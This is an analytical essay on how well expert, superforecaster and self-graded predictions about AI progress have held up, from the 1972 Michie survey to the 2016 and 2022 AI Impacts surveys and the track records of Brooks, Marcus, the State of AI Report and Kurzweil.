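AI Impacts compared predictions made before and after 2000, using its own cleaned version of the data with 65 predictions, and found that both groups gave similar waits for human-level AI. The exception was the six predictions from before 1980, which were all below the overall median of 30 years. That would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. A forecaster can reasonably keep giving the same wait, although decades of new evidence might be expected to change it. Someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year will always put even odds on its arriving within about 23 years, however long it has already failed to appear.

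The bigger problem is who is in the data. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts come from three narrow groups:

- **The earliest AI scientists** made 5 of them.
- **Futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s** made 18.
- **People whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012** made 23.

Muehlhauser counts 29 remaining forecasts, although a total of 65 would require 19. MIRI had close ties to two of these groups. It created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of its founders was active on the mailing lists. A search by people who knew the machine-learning community better might have found quite different forecasts. The database also contains only three predictions from 1971 to 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec, so it provides almost no evidence of what experts believed in those two decades.

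People who volunteer a prediction may also differ from those who answer when asked. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, and about half the surveys gave later dates, by about a decade. Among people who made statements since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. These medians are based on 13 and 16 people, but they suggest that the experts journalists are most likely to quote on AGI also expect it soonest.

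### The 1972 survey

Donald Michie published the first known survey of AI timelines in 1973. He had asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years.

Human-level AI had not arrived by 2022, so about 59% of the respondents to Michie's survey were too optimistic, though the rest may still be right. AI Impacts estimates that the median forecast was fifty years, longer than in most surveys since 2005, but this figure is imprecise because the survey offered no option between 20 and 50 years. Herbert Simon's and Marvin Minsky's confident statements are therefore a poor guide to what their colleagues believed, at least by 1972, when early disappointments may already have made researchers more cautious. Michie doesn't seem to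 have asked how confident respondents were, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the survey.

### Scoring the 2016 survey

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed 352 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. She asked about human-level AI and about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, winning at poker and writing a high-school essay. For each task, respondents estimated how many years it would be until AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do it.

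*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) compares the survey's median answers with what AI could do by February 2023. The answers implied that about nine tasks should have become possible by then, and Levermore judged that ten had, with a 90% confidence range of 7 to 15. The experts' Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Levermore also tested whether altered forecasts would have scored better. One copy of the post gives slightly different scores.

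| Version of the forecasts | Brier score | Score in the other copy |
|---|---|---|
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Every wait 1.2 times as long | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Every wait shortened by a factor of 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Every wait shortened by a factor of 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Waits shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Recalculating from the dates and verdicts in the post gives 0.21. On either set of scores, the experts had the overall pace about right. It is less clear how well they knew which tasks would come first. Nine of the 32 tasks succeeded, and someone who gave every task a 28% chance would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the experts. Levermore saw the shuffled score as a sign that the experts could tell easier tasks from harder ones, but that score came from a single shuffle. The experts did beat the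 average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27, so they had some idea of the order.

Levermore also scored the experts a little too harshly. If they gave a task a 10% chance by year three and a 50% chance by year ten, Levermore counted it as 10% for every year in between, although their implied probability would be higher by year five or six.

The survey's wording makes the verdicts uncertain. It asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A laboratory may never try to build the world's best Angry Birds player, and it may keep a success secret. Levermore counted only what a laboratory had publicly achieved, and allowed for the year of development by testing the forecasts at five and a half years instead of six and a half. This method probably missed some feasible tasks. In a later note,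 Levermore declined to add GPT-4's achievements because they weren't public by February 2023, even though the model seemed to have been fully developed by then.

Scott Alexander graded the same tasks in *Through a Glass Darkly*, written for the magazine Asterisk. He counted six that came earlier than the experts' 50% dates and six that came later or were overdue. He disagreed with Levermore only about the high-school essay, which Alexander thought AI could write by 2023.

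The survey's ten-year forecasts came due in the summer of 2026. Experts had given 15 of the 32 tasks a 50% chance of becoming feasible by then, so if they were well calibrated, seven or eight of those tasks should have become feasible. Levermore had already counted six in February 2023. Two more would bring the total to eight, which would make the forecasts for these tasks either right or too slow. A careful grader would wait until the summer of 2027 to decide, because the definition of "feasible" allows a year.

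### Asking for a year or for a probability

Researchers in Grace's 2016 survey gave different answers to nearly the same question. When asked by what year human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, they gave a median answer of 40 years away, but when asked for the chance that it would exist within 40 years, they gave a median of 30%. For AI producing a song that reaches the American top forty, the answers were ten years when they were asked for a date and 27.5% when they were asked for the chance within ten years. Levermore checked ten of the tasks and found that asking for a probability gave a later forecast for five, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two.

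Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a much larger difference. Respondents expected machines to do "every task" better and more cheaply than people by 2061. But when they were first asked about a list of occupations and then about automating all occupations, the median was 2138. An occupation is made of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Alexander's explanation is that many respondents had never thought about the question and produced an answer on the spot.

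Statistical choices also affect the headline date. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then decide how to combine the curves. Levermore gives the 2016 survey's date for human-level AI as 2056, while Alexander gives it as 2061. A claim such as "experts expect human-level AI by 2061" may be off by decades, apart from any doubt about how much the experts know about the subject.

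### The 2022 survey

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly new respondents, and Alexander found that the new forecasts did far worse than the earlier ones. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. The count is unfair because the earliest date the experts gave was 2024 and Alexander was writing in 2023, so any milestone already reached had to count as early.

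The forecasts for individual milestones are harder to excuse. The experts predicted that AI would become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten a former winner in 2019. Perhaps they assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something that had already happened. But ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years.

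Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the date. If a hard but possible task always sounds six years away, experts will say 2022 when asked in 2016, and 2028 when asked in 2022. In the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date became three years later, about halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away. On this view, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because the numbers of years it usually chose happened to match the speed of progress at the time.

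The experts' median forecast for human-level AI was 2061 in 2016 and 2059 in 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a 2023 survey, conducted after ChatGPT's release, gave 2047. ChatGPT seems to have changed the experts' forecasts more in one year than all the developments of the previous six.

### Mathematics

The experts' worst long-range forecasts were about mathematics. In 2016 they gave AI only a 10% chance by 2031, and a 50% chance by 2051, of matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a very hard contest for North American undergraduates. They gave it a 10% chance by 2026, and a 50% chance by 2066, of proving theorems worthy of the best journals.

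AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in July 2025. Todd (2026) recounts in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI apparently solved a Millennium Prize problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. A laboratory with such systems could surely match the best Putnam competitors, so that task became feasible about 25 years before the experts' 50% date and before even their 10% date. The theorems arrived 40 years before the experts' 50% date, but at about their 10% date. A strict grader might still not count the theorems, because the survey required AI to come up with them as well as prove them.

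By 2022 the experts had brought their 50% dates forward to 2027 for the Putnam and 2037 for the theorems. The Putnam date was nearly right, even though they had done badly on poker and essays. But in another survey, in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers expected AI to solve a famous unsolved problem, such as a Millennium problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one less than two years after that survey.

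Armstrong and Sotala had argued that progress from "insight" is much harder to forecast than progress from "grind", meaning steady work and money. Mathematicians seldom predict when somebody will solve a major problem, because nobody knows what idea it needs. The surveyed researchers apparently assumed that such ideas were a long way off for AI. Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, made a similar mistake. He thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and gave AI only a 7% chance of such a success by the end of 2027.

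### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate and disease. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes. Four of those were about AI, covering three test scores and the Olympiad gold medal. On average, AI experts had given the actual results of these four a 24.6% chance, and superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups had given the gold medal the lowest chance, 8.6% among AI experts and 2.3% among superforecasters.

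These forecasters overestimated another new technology, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. They expected the machines to collect at least 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. So a general distrust of bold claims doesn't explain why they underestimated AI. However, the four AI results aren't independent, because they all reflect the same improvement in language models.

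Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster did not beat a simple formula that assumed no change, or another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend formula. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such formulas, so these results are weaker evidence about AI forecasts than they seem.

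The institute's current panel, LEAP, has also underestimated the pace of progress so far. When its survey opened on 20 April 2026, AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an Anthropic model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes (Forecasting Research Institute reported both figures). Todd, who joined the panel in 2025, forecast higher scores than most members on two other tests by the end of 2026: 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro. AI reached 94% on FrontierMath by September, and had reached 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro a year early.

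The panel did better on the Millennium problems. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The most confident quarter gave about 81% or more, and the least confident quarter gave 30% or less. The most confident quarter seems to have been right, though probably few of them expected it to happen within about a year. Forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by autumn 2026.

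Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts have. In the 2022 tournament, their median date for an advanced AI system was 2060, while the experts' was 2046. On LEAP in 2026, their median date for AGI was 2047, while the experts' was 2050. The definitions differ, so the dates aren't directly comparable, but the superforecasters went from being more sceptical than the experts to being slightly less sceptical.

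### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The most accurate forecasts of recent years came from people who were mostly not senior experts. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its readers to predict AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 421 people took part. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half of all participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

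| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
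| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The starting values for three of the tests include results from o3, an OpenAI model announced in December 2024. Some participants answered before the survey showed o3's results. This makes the accuracy of the FrontierMath forecasts more impressive, because the best score before o3 was 2%.

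The revenue forecast was much too low, partly because the starting value was several months out of date. Epoch AI estimates that revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold from that figure, and tripling would have given only $19.2 billion. The forecasters overestimated the rise in public concern, which barely increased. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from medium to high for the danger that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons, and it did.

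Extending past trends in AI test scores produced accurate forecasts in 2025. Forecasters had more trouble predicting how much people would spend on AI and worry about it, perhaps because they had less data to work from.

### Which way the experts erred

| Forecasts | Subject | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements before 1980 | Human-level AI | Too early |
| 1972 survey | Human-level AI | Too early for most respondents |
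| 2016 survey | Games and robots | Mostly too early |
| 2016 survey | Writing and programming | About right, or up to five years too late |
| 2016 survey | Mathematics | Decades too late |
| 2022 tournament | Exams and mathematics | Too late |
| LEAP, 2025 and 2026 | Mathematics, programming and revenue | Too late or too low |
| AI Digest, for 2025 | Test scores | Close, with more scores too low than too high |

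In the table, experts used to expect too much of AI and now expect too little, but this pattern comes partly from when forecasts are graded. A forecast that AI will do something in 2040 can be shown to be too late as soon as AI does it, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2040. The mathematics forecasts have therefore had years in which they could only be shown to be too late. Questions about a test score on a fixed date don't have this problem, and on those the tournament's experts and the LEAP panel still underestimated AI's progress.

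Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts underestimated AI progress, and both probably apply to other forecasters. He assumed that progress, which sped up in 2024, would fall partway back to its earlier rate. He also misjudged how test scores rise early on. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be only a few doublings from a high one.

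### Whether near-term accuracy says anything about timelines

The people who forecast test scores best have not so far agreed about when human-level AI will arrive. Their timelines would deserve more weight if they did. In the AI Digest survey, participants who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the scores slightly more accurately than those who expected it by then, but the difference was small enough that it could easily be chance. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, because participants were about right on test scores, a naive reading would put human-level AI on track for 2030, their median date. But the same scores would support the other participants' later dates just as well.

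Both groups can forecast test scores correctly because their disagreement is about what the tests measure. Epoch AI gives the examples of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades. Someone with Erdil's view can predict that scores will rise rapidly and still think they are weak evidence of whether AI can do a real job, where the goals are less clear and it takes longer to find out whether the work was good.

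In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 settled short-term questions showed no link to their beliefs about the long-term risk of human extinction. This is evidence about risk more than about dates for human-level AI, and most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI.

There is still a case for moving timelines earlier. If experts keep underestimating AI because they wrongly expect progress to slow, the same mistake probably makes their dates for human-level AI too late. The case is weaker for definitions that include physical work, since the 2016 experts expected robots, among other things, too soon.

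A more direct test comes in 2030, because tournament participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered. The result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one if Bostrom says so, but otherwise it will favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to one, leaving the two groups almost as hard to tell apart by accuracy as they are now.

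## Researchers who grade their own predictions

Few people have a long record of dated predictions about AI, and most of them grade their predictions themselves. They know better than anyone what they meant, but they also have the most to gain from a generous reading.

### Rodney Brooks

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran the AI laboratory at MIT, published three tables of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) starts from the observation that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. Brooks promised to review the tables every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will have just turned 95.

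Most entries have one of three labels. "NET 2028" (no earlier than) means the event will not happen before 2028, "BY 2028" means it will have happened by then, and "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means it will not happen before 2050. As the years pass, Brooks colours the dates green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic (Brooks, 2020, *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*). He leaves the 2018 wording unchanged and comments in a separate column.

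Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though they were a little too optimistic overall. These are some of the results for AI and robotics:

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's comment by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Arrived in 2023: large language models |
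| Press and researchers stop using the Turing test to measure progress | NET 2022 | Has happened |
| A conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repeated patterns | Laboratory demonstration NET 2023, in use 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Demonstration NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | No demonstration |
| A robot that can get around almost any American home | Demonstration NET 2026 | No demonstration |
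| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Very slow progress |

A strict grader would leave the prediction in the first row open until 2027 is over, because it was about something "beyond deep learning" and language models are a form of deep learning. Brooks himself describes them as built on top of deep learning networks. The row looks like his best result because he had added in 2018 that researchers would already be working on the next big thing and would have published papers about it. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind large language models, had come out in June 2017. Brooks admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the date.

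### Why "no earlier than" usually passes

A "no earlier than" prediction is correct if the event does not happen before the given date. Brooks said that no robot would demonstrate the last ten yards of a delivery before 2025. None did, so he was right, and he will still be right if no robot ever does. He would also have been right if he had chosen 2020. An earlier date makes this kind of prediction safer, so anyone can build a nearly perfect record by choosing dates close to the present.

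Brooks's prediction about electric cars shows that a prediction can be correct and still far from what happens. He said that they would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was under 8.5%. Brooks calls the prediction solid and also "probably wildly optimistic". In 2020 he considered using a paler blue for "no earlier than" dates that had turned green years before, when there was still no sign of the event. This would have shown readers which correct predictions were far off.

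The three tables contain 53 dates or labels. Of these, 36 are "no earlier than" dates and six are "not in my lifetime", so about four-fifths pass if the event doesn't happen in time. Only ten are "by" dates. The most informative entries combine two labels into a window. For example, Brooks expected private companies to be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week no earlier than 2022 and by 2026. He was right about the first date but wrong about the second.

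A prediction that something won't happen is informative when other people predict that it will. Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his account none of those had come true. He disagreed with confident executives and turned out to be right, but he chose which forecasts to list, so they may not represent the whole industry.

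### "Hemming and hawing"

Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, had a service in San Francisco that he agreed "looks and feels like this". Brooks (2025) added a category called "hemming and hawing" instead of marking the prediction wrong. The category is for things that look like what he said would take much longer but are not what companies had promised.

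His reason is that Waymo's cars get help from people. Remote staff can tell a car to go round a stopped truck, for example, and Brooks cites reports of an intervention every mile or two. He thinks this matters because driverless taxis were supposed to transform taxi economics by removing the driver, and paying people to help the cars reduces the saving. There was evidence of this help in December 2025, when stationary Waymos blocked intersections during a power cut in San Francisco. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals but had sometimes requested confirmation from a person that it was safe, and that so many requests created a backlog.

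Some readers think Brooks is changing the rules to suit himself. In calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, the commenter bhelkey accused him of "pretty heavy handed rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo had reported about 10,000 miles per "disengagement" in 2024. Another commenter replied that a disengagement means a full return to manual control and doesn't include remote advice, and that the companies keep the frequency of that advice secret. bhelkey then accepted that a car needing help every 10 to 20 minutes would not count as self-driving. In an earlier thread, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), one reader complained that the criteria were so ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did could meet them. Another wanted predictions like these on an independent site such as Metaculus.

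The charge is stronger for the home robot. In 2018 Brooks specified only a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. In 2026 he ruled out small four-legged robots because they are unsafe around children and can't do anything useful once they arrive. As bhelkey noted, neither condition was in the prediction. Another commenter defended Brooks by saying that these robots barge through clutter instead of navigating around it. Brooks didn't make that argument, but it is better than his because it uses the original wording.

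However, Brooks seems to demand a lot of machines even when doing so lowers his score. In January 2024 he wrote that ChatGPT had met half of his prediction about a conversational agent, because it didn't fall into recognisable patterns, but that it lacked lasting memory. Two years later he marked himself too optimistic and described the missing agent as one that "understands the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations", a much higher standard than the one he set in 2018.

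### The mid-2026 revision

In the summer of 2026, Brooks decided to drop the long tables from his yearly posts because few prediction dates were left. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) reprints shorter versions of the tables with the original dates, and in it he judges seven predictions before their deadlines. Nineteen remain open, all for 2030 or later, including five marked "not in my lifetime".

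Six of the seven early verdicts are for "no earlier than" predictions, and Brooks says he was right about all of them. Three had dates in 2028, about 18 months away. They cover driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest American cities, robots that help elderly people with several physical tasks, and robots that deliver parcels indoors. He argues that nobody had reliably demonstrated either kind of robot, so neither could be in use by 2028. His argument is probably right, but it relies on his own view of how slowly robotics moves, which the predictions were meant to test.

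The seventh verdict covers the "by 2026" half of the space tourism prediction. That half failed because one company was still building new vehicles and the other had paused its flights for two years. Brooks introduces his two early space verdicts as correct predictions, but admits a few paragraphs later that he "was too optimistic" about this one.

Brooks also loosened his definition of a driverless taxi. For the prediction about 50 cities, a service with remote staff now counts, as long as nobody sits in a front seat to supervise. This makes the prediction easier to refute, but was unlikely to change the result. Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to be in ten by the end of 2026, so it would have had to add about forty in 2027 to reach 50. Under the same definition, the prediction about a single city before 2032 would have failed already. Brooks doesn't apply it there, and the same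 post still uses Waymo as an example of hemming and hawing.

Brooks's five new predictions for the decade to 2036 will be harder to grade. One is that the dexterity of humanoid robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands". He adds that it may improve markedly and still be pathetic, which leaves the grading almost entirely to his own judgment. He also has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots.

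### Gary Marcus

Gary Marcus's list for 2025 had 25 predictions: 17 with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. He gave himself 16 out of 17 for the high-confidence predictions, mentioning some of the results but not going through them one by one, and gave no total for the other eight. At least one of those eight, that valuations would fall, doesn't look like a success, because he conceded in his next list that they "may go up before they fall".

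The 17 predictions can be sorted by what had to happen for each to come true. The table leaves out one of them, which stands for three earlier predictions.

| What it took | Predictions for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Something doesn't happen | No AGI; no humanoid robot remotely as capable as the cartoon robot Rosie; few if any radiologists replaced; less than 10% of the workforce replaced; no system solves more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage |
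| Things stay much as they are | Copyright lawsuits; little American consumer protection from generative AI; driverless cars in a modest number of cities; early previews of OpenAI products; safety institutes with little legal power |
| The grader judges it so | Unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors each "continue to haunt" AI; agents are hyped but "far from reliable"; profits are "modest or nonexistent"; power use is a major problem |

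Most of the predictions in the first two groups were safe, because large professions rarely disappear within a year and lawsuits usually take longer than that. On AGI, Marcus did disagree with Elon Musk, who had guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. But few forecasters agreed with Musk, so Marcus deserves little credit for doubting him.

The last group is harder to assess. If "continue to haunt" means that AI still makes some mistakes, the prediction could fail only if a system made none. If it means that mistakes make AI useless for most work, the prediction was bolder, and a grader would need evidence about that work. Marcus made an exception for "very narrow use cases" in his claim about agents. Brooks, a critic of AI hype, wrote at the end of 2025 that coding assistants had made real progress, and called programming a "high impact,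 but narrow use field". A grader who thinks programming is a broad field might give Marcus only partial credit.

Marcus reports his wrong predictions as well as his successes. When he reviewed his predictions for 2024, he wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", who valued OpenAI at more than $150 billion in a funding round he hadn't been sure would happen. He also thought his prediction that 2024 would be the year of AI disillusionment was overstated but perhaps deserved partial credit. Without a rule for partial credit, readers can't tell whether he treated similar cases the same way. Other people have since used language models to grade a dataset of his claims.

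His list for 2026 was shorter, and in early December it looked like this:

- **No AGI in 2026 or 2027.** This stays open for another year. Marcus doubted that many people would still publicly disagree, but by autumn several prominent forecasters expected AGI or something close to it in 2027.
- **Home robots will be "all demo and very little product".** This looks right so far. In the summer Brooks still saw only "humanoid theater" on tidy sets, though he had made the same prediction himself.
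- **Work on world models and neurosymbolic AI will escalate.** Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with hand-written rules or logic. Yann LeCun's new company supports the first half, but Marcus set no measure of "escalate".
- **AI will be an issue in the midterm elections for the first time.** This looks right. According to the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), opposition to data centres became a campaign issue, and critics of them won primaries.
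- **People will remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble.** Nothing that happened in 2026 could refute this, because Marcus allowed for valuations to rise first.

Marcus's seventh prediction was that his list would be less accurate than the one for 2025, which creates a small paradox if the other six all come true. If the seventh is wrong, he has six out of seven, or 86%, which is below the previous year's 94% and makes the seventh right. If it is right, he has 100%, which makes it wrong.

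### The State of AI Report

Since 2018, each edition of Nathan Benaich's State of AI Report has ended with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months. The next edition grades each one and gives a short reason for the verdict. The report has a written rule for predictions that are partly right. As of the State of AI Report (2026), the 69 graded predictions were 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses.

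Counting only the hits gives 33 out of 69, or 48%. A second published figure, with each of the 13 partials counted as half a hit, is 39.5 out of 69, or 57%. Leaving out the partials would give 59%, and counting them as full hits would give 67%.

Half credit for partials made the most difference in the latest round. Of the ten predictions from 2025, two were hits, five were partials and three were misses. The score is 20% if only hits count, by far the worst year in the record. With half credit, the score is 45%, slightly better than the 44% for 2018.

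The authors grade a prediction as "partial" when it was right in direction but failed a specific condition. For example, they predicted that Donald Trump would issue an order to ban state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump issued an order against state AI laws, but the authors found no such ruling. A strict grader who required both events would call this a miss. The authors also gave a partial for a predicted investigation into a generative AI company's conduct during the 2024 election, commenting, "Not yet, but there's still time."

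The researchers graded some of their hits generously too. In 2021 they predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best accuracy on the ImageNet test, 90.88%, with a tenth of the leading model's 2.44 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They counted this as a hit based on a model that scored 89.53% with 475 million parameters, about a fifth of the leading model's total. That model missed both thresholds, so by their own definition they should have graded the prediction a partial at best.

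The authors promise never to edit a prediction after publication. But the 2024 edition "broadened" the wording of one prediction to "acquires or builds", according to a note beside it. That prediction, about a large AI company and chips for running AI models, was marked correct. The note at least lets readers find the change, which they couldn't do if they had only a total, like the one Marcus gives.

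They grade timing strictly. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. They marked the prediction wrong a year later and did not change the grade, although chips were central to American export controls by 2022.

### What a hit rate means without a base rate

Marcus's 94% and the State of AI Report's 48% aren't comparable because the predicted events had different base rates, meaning how often events of a given kind happen anyway. Most of Marcus's high-confidence predictions were that the usual thing would happen, while most of the report's were that something unusual would. The report argues that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing".

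How good 48% is depends on how often events like those in the report happen, which nobody has measured. If they happened one time in five, random choice would give about 14 hits out of 69, and 33 would be impressive. If they happened half the time, random choice would give 34 or 35, and 33 would be no evidence of skill.

Whether the authors outscore a hypothetical critic who denied all 69 predictions depends on how partly correct predictions are counted. Thirty-six of the predictions didn't fully come true, so if partly correct ones count as wrong, the critic would score 52% and the authors 48%. If they count as half for both sides, the critic would score 43% and the authors 57%.

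The report also includes safer predictions. It was marked correct for predicting that Nvidia's challengers would not significantly weaken its position and that global AI governance would make limited progress beyond voluntary commitments. In 2019 it predicted that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles that year, and the highest figure it found was 1.45 million.

The blogger Dan Luu, who graded a number of well-known forecasters, gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%. Luu explained that Caplan mostly makes very conservative predictions and takes the other side of people's bad bets. This is a good way to win money from overconfident people, but it may not help anyone foresee new developments.

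### Ray Kurzweil, graded twice

Ray Kurzweil's grading of his own predictions can be tested directly, because other people have graded many of the same ones. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and three wrong. Adding the first two groups gave him 127 out of 147, or 86%.

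Stuart Armstrong, who also analysed the 95 timelines, wasn't satisfied with the existing assessments and asked volunteers to judge the predictions. According to *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, he split the text into 172 statements and recruited nine people from online forums. Each received the statements in a different random order and rated them on a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) also reports on a second group, who worked through a volunteering website called Youtopia.

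Kurzweil doesn't seem to have published a similar count for 2019, but 34 volunteers graded those predictions in 2020, and Slashdot reported their results.

| Predictions for | Grader | Number | True, or nearly | False, or nearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 67% |

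The missing percentages are predictions that Kurzweil called partly correct or that volunteers couldn't decide. Kurzweil's figure for 2009 is 44 points higher than that of Armstrong's volunteers. The two groups of volunteers differed by 12 points, so neither figure is definitive, but both are far below Kurzweil's.

Lenient timing explains only a little of the gap. Kurzweil used "essentially correct" for 12 predictions that he expected to come true within a year or a couple of years of the deadline. If these are not counted as correct, his score falls only to 78%. In a film he made, a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that he would then lose his bet with Mitchell Kapor, but argues that his vision would still be essentially right, because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. That is a reasonable reply to those critics, but a prediction for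 2029 would still be wrong.

The score also depends on how graders divide the text into predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes an earlier count in which Kurzweil found 108 predictions for 2009 in the same book and put 102 of them, or 94%, in the top two groups. Two of Armstrong's 172 statements come from one passage about roads. One is that intelligent roads are in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and the other is that local roads are still mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first as false and the second as true, while another grader might have counted the pair as one failure. But even with 25 false statements added to his 147 and nothing else changed, Kurzweil would still have scored 127 out of 172, or 74%.

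Most of the gap must therefore come from how the graders interpreted the words and the facts. Kurzweil predicted that computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings. He marked this correct partly because people carried computers in their shirt pockets, and cited a range of clothes with up to 24 pockets for gadgets. He marked "most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct by counting music players and cameras as portable computers. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He got close to a dozen by including the printer on the desk, and expected multi-core chips to take the number past twelve because he counted each core as a computer.

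Some of Kurzweil's objections to his critics are fair. One critic marked as false his prediction that there would be displays that project images directly onto the eye, but Kurzweil had said only that they would exist, and the American army had been using them for several years. A volunteer who had never seen one could easily make the same mistake. A commenter on Armstrong's results suggested that volunteers might underestimate how widespread new technology was, while Kurzweil overestimated it.

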